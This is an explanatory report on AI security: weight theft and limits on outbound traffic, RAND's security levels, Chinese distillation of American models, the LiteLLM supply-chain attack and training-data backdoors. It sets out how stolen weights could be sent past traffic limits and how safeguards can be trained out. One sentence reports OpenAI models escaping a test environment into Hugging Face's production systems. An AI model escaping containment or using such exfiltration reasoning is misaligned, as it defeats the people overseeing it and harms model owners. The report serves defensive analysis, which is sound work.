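A stolen chip design is useful only to someone with access to a suitable factory, while a trained model's weights are closer to a finished product. Anyone who has them, along with enough chips and fairly standard software, can run the model without paying for the training.

After a thief steals a model's weights, the company that owns them can change its passwords, but it cannot switch off the copy on someone else's computers. The company may not notice the theft, because it still has its own copy. The thief can also train the model further to remove its safeguards, such as refusals to help with cyberattacks.

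Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. Serving many users also still takes many chips, which Chinese companies lack, but a government that wanted the model for a few hundred intelligence analysts or hackers would need far fewer chips. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, without stealing the weights.

The size of the file is the owner's main advantage. A model with one trillion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that China's Moonshot AI published in 2025, is about that size. At 100 megabits a second, a fast home connection, the transfer would take:

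1 terabyte = 8,000,000 megabits

8,000,000 / 100 = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

A data centre's connection may be a hundred times faster, which cuts the transfer time to about 13 minutes. If the owner limits outbound traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same transfer takes about 93 days.

The limit has to leave room for the model's answers. Suppose a server produces 5,000 tokens a second for all its users, at about four bytes each. That is 0.16 megabits a second, and sending one terabyte at that rate would take about 579 days. But an attacker who controlled 100 such servers could send a different part of the file from each and finish in under six days. The owner therefore needs a limit on the whole group of servers as well as on each one. An attacker could also shrink the file, for example by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight, which halves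 the time and makes the model slightly worse.

A limit on outbound data mainly gives a company more time to notice a theft, and Google took 19 months to notice Ding's. It doesn't stop an employee from copying the file to a thumb drive and walking out. Laboratories also need to control who can access the machines, and to require a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights.

### RAND's five levels and the laboratories' claims

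The usual scale for these defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. Sella Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attack a laboratory at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
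| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agency, in a standard operation | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

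RAND advised laboratories to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and test their defences with simulated attacks. It judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies.

The scale is based on human attackers, and AI has since made attacks cheaper. An operation that needed ten skilled people in 2024 may now need two and a set of AI agents. The descriptions of the attackers are still useful, but a laboratory that could have stopped a $1 million attack in 2024 can't assume the same defences would stop one now.

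The laboratories publicly claim security well below level 5. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had adopted more than 100 security measures for its most capable model at the time, including limits on outbound traffic and two-person approval. It claimed protection against most criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. RAND's level 3 is similar but includes protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but this is a target for the whole industry, not a description of the company's own defences. OpenAI has described individual measures without placing itself on the scale. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked outside connections unless staff had approval.

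### The October 2026 incidents

Two incidents in October 2026 tested parts of these defences, though neither company found that anyone had taken weights. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed security research standards.

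On 9 October federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at the company. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The engineer has since pleaded not guilty. A judge kept the engineer in custody after prosecutors cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). Those ties do not establish that the engineer was working for the Saudi government.

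Both assurances about weights come from the companies themselves, which have strong reasons to reassure customers. The Anthropic intrusion suggests that the company keeps its weights apart from ordinary office software. But staff names and internal messages can help someone planning a second attack choose whom to deceive or bribe.

A limit on outbound data would not stop a hidden recorder from capturing a conversation about a better training method. Such a method may take only a few minutes to explain, so laboratories cannot rely on file size to protect it, as they partly can with a terabyte of weights. A competitor with enough chips could use the method to build its own models.

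### What tighter security costs

Foreign-born researchers are likely to bear much of the burden. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Deemed-export rules already limit what some foreign-born researchers may see at work.

Security cases can go wrong. Under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors charged Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, with fraud over alleged Chinese ties, but a judge acquitted him on every count in 2021 (LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021)). In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Worried scientists may have been more likely to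 answer, so the true share could be lower. Ding also complained that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Chhabria rejected the complaint in June 2026 (Law360's *USA v. Ding*).

Chinese recruiters seek out Chinese-born engineers, as Reuters found with ASML, and Beijing can pressure their relatives in China, which supports the case for screening these engineers more closely. But most of them have done nothing wrong, and screening by origin would have missed Levandowski. Limits on copying and access apply to every employee and would have caught more of what Ding did. Treating researchers as suspects could also drive some of them to China, and they would take their knowledge with them legally.

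The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI staff on one project could discuss it only with colleagues cleared for it. Such secrecy makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer people can notice a safety problem or challenge a decision.

Safety researchers outside the companies sometimes need to examine the calculations inside a model, for example to study how it represents a lie. Ordinary paid access shows only the model's answers. Researchers can use open-weight models instead, but the results may not apply to the strongest closed ones. Companies could let them run experiments on secured machines without giving them a copy of the weights. This would protect the weights, but each company would still decide who may study its models and what they may publish.

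## Distillation of American models by Chinese companies

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Developers call this distillation, and many use it lawfully to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American officials accuse six Chinese companies of using it on American models in breach of the owners' terms, often through false accounts. The evidence that Chinese companies collected answers from American models is fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that those answers explain the quality of Chinese models.

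### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. In the original technique, the student learned from the probability the teacher gave to every possible answer, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. A company that distils a competitor's model usually sees only text, so it works in four steps:

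1. It chooses prompts in the areas where the student is weak. A coding prompt may also need a working software environment, so that the student can practise on the same task later.
2. It collects the teacher's answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It filters the answers, for example by running the code and throwing away programs that fail.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning.

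The teacher model's reasoning is valuable because it contains a method that the student model can apply to new problems. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore hide much of it.

After fine-tuning, developers usually train the student with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A teacher can also help at this stage by writing the tasks or grading the attempts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models this way on a large scale, because it would cost too much and such grading is unreliable. Lambert expects distillation to help most during fine-tuning, where a typical dataset has about a million prompts.

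### What the student learns

Distillation is good at teaching a model to reason through problems with checkable answers. In a 2025 experiment called s1, researchers fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems, using reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

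DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its 2025 paper on R1, its first widely used reasoning model. A model with 32 billion weights scored 73% on the 2024 AIME, a math contest, after training on R1's answers. The same starting model scored 47% after extensive reinforcement learning instead. Distillation took less computing power and produced better results, at least for a model of that size.

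In both experiments, the student model already had extensive mathematical knowledge, and distillation mainly improved its ability to use it. A million answers can't replace the trillions of tokens that give a large model its general knowledge, so distillation is a poor way to add such knowledge. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. In 2025, the OpenThoughts project found that student models improved more when trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than on answers from R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. Lambert concludes that the newest American models may not be the most useful to Chinese developers.

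Distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead, where an initial set of answers from their models could help a student model get started. Much work would remain after that, and Lambert thinks distillation is contributing a smaller share of the final result as developers do more reinforcement learning.

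### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of getting around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges between those accounts and Claude.

Many of the accounts belonged to resellers that spread requests over a large network and replaced each account Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it recognised the distillation because tens of thousands of near-identical prompts targeted the same narrow skill.

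DeepSeek allegedly used its accounts to ask Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also asked for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. MiniMax was training a model when Anthropic released a new version of Claude, and it moved nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

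Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and request metadata. It says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is better evidence than similar answers from two models, but Anthropic has not published the underlying data. It also competes with these companies and used the episode to argue for chip controls. OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI is also a competitor, but two companies with separate records made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

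In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified these counts.

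### What the answers would cost

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges it reported in February come to:

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

Anthropic has charged $15 per million tokens for answers from its mid-priced models. At that price:

32,000 × $15 = $480,000

| Company | Claude exchanges alleged | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
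| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | $864,000 |

The true cost could be well above or below this. A long coding task can use 20,000 tokens, which would raise the total for the first three companies to about $4.8 million. But resellers charge less than the official price, and prompts cost less than answers.

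Even the higher figure is small for a company that trains large models, and Anthropic spent far more developing the model that produced the answers. A fine would therefore have to be much larger than the price of the answers to deter anyone.

The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its value. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 32 billion tokens would be only 0.2% of that. But Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges would be more than three times the size of a typical fine-tuning dataset, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would be about 15% of one. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's exchanges were probably for a small experiment or to start training an internal model.

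### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The six are Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February. The agencies also allege that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

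The advisory describes a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and software that switched routes when a provider blocked one. Companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies say all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean the government ordered it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

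The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. DeepSeek stated in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have needed about 370 billion tokens of answers from American models to double that figure. The agencies mention only "billions" for all six companies combined, so the omitted research probably cost much more than the omitted answers.

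### Whether the dates fit

The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Listed source model | Released | Next V3 or R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
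| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, late August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Later versions could explain the whole list. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, so either the list or the agencies' dates must be wrong. The agencies may have merged evidence from different periods. They also say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax did release an updated version, M2.1, that December.

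Despite these errors, DeepSeek may still have distilled OpenAI's models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough to be used in training the first V3 and R1, the two models that made DeepSeek famous, and Microsoft's researchers had reportedly seen people linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024. But the advisory gives little reason to think that Claude or Gemini contributed to either model. It also lists GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model under a licence that lets anyone distil it.

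The hardest case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, had been available only since 9 June, and a US export order took it offline for part of the 37 days before K3's release.

Moonshot could still have collected the data in time. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, and at that rate a million-prompt dataset would take two days to fill. Training takes longer, and Moonshot fine-tuned an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, before its reinforcement learning. If K3 followed the same order, Moonshot would have needed Fable's answers before reinforcement learning, the long final stage, began. Moonshot could instead have added a short round of fine-tuning near the end, or used Fable to write or grade some tasks late in training.

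The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, first made the accusation in July but presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Lambert judged in August that Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher. K3 may have been trained on some of Fable's answers, but it probably owes more to older Claude models, which the agencies also list and which Moonshot had months to use.

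Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). If Bessent meant that some Chinese models call themselves Claude, that is evidence of distillation, because a model trained to predict Claude's text can pick up its name. It isn't proof, because the web now contains plenty of chatbot text that any developer might collect.

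### The replies from China

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The three that Anthropic accused in February had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek responded to an older accusation, saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs but that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

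China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless the day after the advisory, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

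Beijing's reply is partly correct. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, according to *The distillation panic* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones. But Nvidia used models that their owners had published for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of using false accounts to reach a service it had closed to them. Beijing's reply does not address that accusation.

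### How much distillation contributed

Nobody outside the companies can measure how good a Chinese model would have been without training on the outputs of American models. Fedasiuk favours sanctions but thinks many people in Washington overestimate the effect of distillation. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and thinks ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet is among China's strongest developers.

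Benchmark scores do not establish how distillation has affected the gap between American and Chinese models. SCSP measures the gap with an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about nine by November 2025. That growth came in a year when Chinese companies were allegedly distilling on an industrial scale. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158. Better American models can widen the gap even while distillation helps Chinese ones, so SCSP warns against treating the trend as evidence of cause.

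The most direct evidence of an effect comes from Z.AI. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because American defences against distillation had improved, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Z.AI relied on distillation enough for better defences to help delay a flagship model. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, and companies often miss deadlines for several reasons. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that month, a smaller model that it says matches rivals with three or four times as many weights.

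Distillation may also limit the companies that depend on it. When the White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last once American companies learned to block the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *The distillation panic* relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that companies that always copy the leader never learn to overtake it. If so, cutting them off could make them stronger competitors in the long run.

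### Defences and what they cost users

The agencies recommend that providers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend that providers share what they find with other model companies, cloud platforms and resellers, because each company sees only part of a campaign that uses many routes. Finally, they recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

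An altered answer might contain less reasoning, reach the correct result in a different way, or use another style. SecureWorld explains that the agencies want providers to hide these changes from suspects, who would otherwise switch accounts, but to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about them.

The trouble is that distillers look a lot like heavy users. A company testing a customer-service bot may also send thousands of similar prompts. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else:

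24,000 × 0.9 = 21,600 distillers

9,976,000 × 0.005 = 49,880 other customers

About 70% of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary customers, who would pay full price for worse answers with no warning and no way to appeal. A customer who is wrongly blocked at least knows it and can complain. Providers could limit the harm by altering answers only after a person has reviewed the evidence, but review takes time, and a campaign can move to a new model within a day.

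Anthropic has also tightened its checks on education accounts, start-ups and security researchers, because distillers often abused programmes for these groups. Sharing data with competitors could raise antitrust concerns, so Sokhansanj suggests that the government issue guidance on what companies may lawfully exchange. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who should organise the sharing.

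### Whether copied models lose safeguards

Anthropic also says illicit distillation is a safety risk. It spends heavily to stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and says models built this way are unlikely to keep those protections.

Distillation could plausibly copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards. A distiller wants useful answers and has reason to discard refusals, so the student model sees few examples of refusing. Some of Claude's protections are also filters separate from the model, and training on its answers doesn't copy them. The student is also unlikely to absorb Claude's caution indirectly. Researchers showed in 2025 that a student can pick up hidden preferences from its teacher model even through lists of numbers, but this mostly worked when both came from the same base model.

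*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Kimi K3 that Britain and the United States ran in July. In the first, ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks from known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The second is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American score on ExploitBench.

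| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks where the model could run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 did better than the previous leading open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. Because K3 completed the network attack once, the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access.

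The institutes called these results preliminary. K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results do not compare how often each model refuses in normal use.

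The assessment therefore shows that K3's safeguards against cyber misuse were weak, but does not show that distillation weakened them. Moonshot would have had to train K3 to refuse such requests whether or not K3 learned from Claude, and Moonshot may have chosen not to.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind. American models with their safeguards on refuse many requests for attack code, and a model distilled from them can't copy answers they don't give. If so, the safeguards also keep some dangerous skills from spreading. Alternatively, Moonshot may have done less training on cyber tasks. The test results fit both explanations.

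Publishing the weights is more dangerous than distillation in this respect. UK AISI warns that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. That would be true of K3 even if it had inherited all of Claude's refusals.

### Whether it is theft

The law on stolen property fits distillation badly, though American officials often call it theft. A distiller gets only answers that the owner's service sent out, not the weights that make up the model. Sokhansanj rules out copyright, because American law doesn't protect text that an AI wrote without enough human authorship. Patents don't help either, since learning from a model's answers doesn't copy a patented method.

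Trade secret law is a closer fit, but it requires owners to take reasonable steps to keep their secrets, and any customer can get a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj says the case would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's complete private reasoning, which is hidden from customers, but in July saw no evidence that they had. Lambert believes that Chinese companies do get reasoning out of American models, and that the data would be hard to train on without it. But when DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer, Claude wrote a new explanation, which could differ from the hidden original and so may not reveal the secret.

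Distillers who break the terms of use can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, but a breach of contract is not normally a crime. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took payment to search a database had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database. A customer who misuses a valid account could make a similar argument.

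False accounts are easier to prosecute. If Anthropic bans a company and it returns under invented names, prosecutors can argue that it bypassed a barrier meant to keep it out. Sokhansanj cites a case in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used other people's credentials on a public website to reach protected records. The legal risk for Moonshot or MiniMax therefore comes mainly from how they reached Claude rather than from what they did with its answers.

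American companies trained their own models on text from across the web, often without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors over books from pirate sites. This doesn't excuse the use of false accounts for distillation, but it makes it harder for American companies to argue that learning from someone else's published words is theft.

### Proposed sanctions

Sanctions require much less proof than a prosecution. Just Security proposes imposing them in three stages. The first would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which would block licensed chip sales to them. A presidential order would then target the people and resellers behind the campaigns and stop American cloud companies from renting the three firms computing power for training. If the firms continued the campaigns, the Treasury would freeze their American assets and bar Americans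 from dealing with them.

Z.AI's record suggests that the first stage would achieve little on its own. BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, under its other name, Zhipu, for allegedly helping China's military. The agencies say it had still distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026. The list restricts what Z.AI can buy but doesn't stop a reseller from opening accounts for it. The proposal also leaves out Alibaba, a far bigger company and the target of Anthropic's largest accusation. Full sanctions on Alibaba would also affect its foreign customers.

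Just Security argues that governments must act because companies' own defences cannot change the distillers' incentives. The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence that these defences can. A distiller that pays more for each account and can't trust the answers gains less from continuing, even if nobody punishes it.

In April a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. Fedasiuk wants any penalties to target large-scale fraud rather than distillation, because a broad ban would be unenforceable and would hurt smaller American developers. Many of these developers also build on Chinese open-weight models, and nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off access to them. A rule against every model trained, even indirectly, on the output of American models would be especially hard to apply, since nobody can reliably trace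 which answers a model learned from.

Sanctions on resellers and on individuals who ran false accounts would avoid most of these problems. They would also give Beijing less reason to retaliate than sanctions on China's leading AI companies, while China can still restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need.

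## Compromised software packages and poisoned models

Export controls and sanctions do not protect a buyer whose lawful supplier delivers an altered component. In March 2026, criminals added password-stealing code to LiteLLM, a free software package that lets programs use models from many AI companies through a single interface. Users downloaded the altered versions about 119,000 times within hours. Researchers have shown how an attacker could also plant a fault in a model through its training data. Nobody has published evidence of such a fault in the models of DeepSeek, which several governments ban from official devices for other reasons.

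### How criminals altered LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free tool that developers use to scan software for security flaws. According to Akamai, a criminal group called TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy project around the end of February. On 19 March it used the token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy component for automated build systems. Any project that fetched the component by one of those labels then ran the attackers' code.

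A routine security scan with Trivy gave attackers the means to publish releases as LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build system: it fetched Trivy without requiring a particular verified copy, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and kept long-lived passwords for publishing releases in that environment.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two new versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. They did not change the project's source code, so a developer who read it would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched computers for passwords and cloud-service keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. This code ran in version 1.82.7 only when a program loaded one part of the package, but in 1.82.8 it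 ran whenever Python started, including during installation.

A bug in the attackers' code exposed the attack. The code, in version 1.82.8, kept launching new copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a plug-in for an AI coding tool had fetched LiteLLM automatically, without McMahon choosing to install it. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for days or weeks.

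### Who was exposed and what it cost

Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The download rates are closer than the totals:

46,996 / 46 ≈ 1,020 a minute

119,000 / 152 ≈ 780 a minute

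The disagreement is therefore mostly about time. PyPI carried out the quarantine itself, so its figure is probably better. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because one company's build system may download the same package many times a day.

Users' exposure depended largely on whether developers had "pinned" LiteLLM to one exact version or let the installer take the newest. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the altered versions. LiteLLM's ready-made server image pinned its components, so customers who used it were not exposed.

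In August the security firm CloudSEK said it had obtained about 434,000 of the stolen files, which pointed to possible exposure at more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) cautions that this figure is not a victim count. A researcher quoted by TechRadar said some of the stolen keys still worked nearly five months after the attack, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

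The only cost estimate covers TeamPCP's whole campaign, which also hit Trivy and several other tools. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police put the clean-up cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and estimated that the campaign had compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed over 500,000 passwords and keys. On 26 August, police charged two men from Perth, aged 21 and 23, accusing them of being principal participants. No court had ruled on the charges when police announced these figures. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) describes extortion rather than spying for a government, but an intelligence agency could use the same method and would probably take more care not to crash its victims' computers.

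The breach at Mercor, a start-up that hires experts to produce training data for AI companies, shows how tampering can lead to technology leakage. Mercor confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The breach may have revealed how these companies train their models. If so, protecting their model weights did not prevent the leak, though there is no public evidence that a rival obtained the information. The breach also exposed contractors' personal data, including biometrics and screenshots of their computers, and Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April, according to OECD's *Mercor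 Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

### Why AI adds to the risk

Criminals were altering software packages long before language models existed, but AI developers rely on a few shared libraries, some of which hold valuable keys. A company that uses LiteLLM, for example, may give it access to its OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounts at once. LiteLLM remained widely used after the attack. PyPI put normal use in March at 15 to 20 million installations a week, or 64 to 86 million in 30 days, and pepy.tech's *litellm* lists 114 million downloads in the 30 days to 5 December.

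Developers also download models as files from public repositories such as Hugging Face, and an older file format can contain commands as well as weights. The security company JFrog reported in 2024 that it had found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the computer that opened it. The newer safetensors format removes this danger by storing weights without commands, but the weights themselves can still make a model behave harmfully.

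The repositories are also targets. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, running a security test with reduced safeguards, escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. An intruder who replaced a popular model there would reach everyone who later downloaded it.

AI agents increase the risk because they choose and install packages themselves, often unsupervised, and sometimes request packages that don't exist. In a 2025 study, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code, and about 20% of the packages the models recommended were invented. A criminal can register a malicious package under an invented name and wait for an agent to install it. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but they also install far more software.

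Malicious code can target AI agents directly. The FBI says that Miasma, a worm that spread in June 2026, steals passwords, uses them to infect more packages, and alters configuration files. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that agents working with infected projects can carry the malicious code into other software, and that some of that code could end up in the training data of new models.

### Poisoning a model through its training data

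An attacker could plant a backdoor in a model (a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) with little risk that anyone would find it by inspection. An experienced programmer can read the compromised LiteLLM code and find the part that steals passwords, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction.

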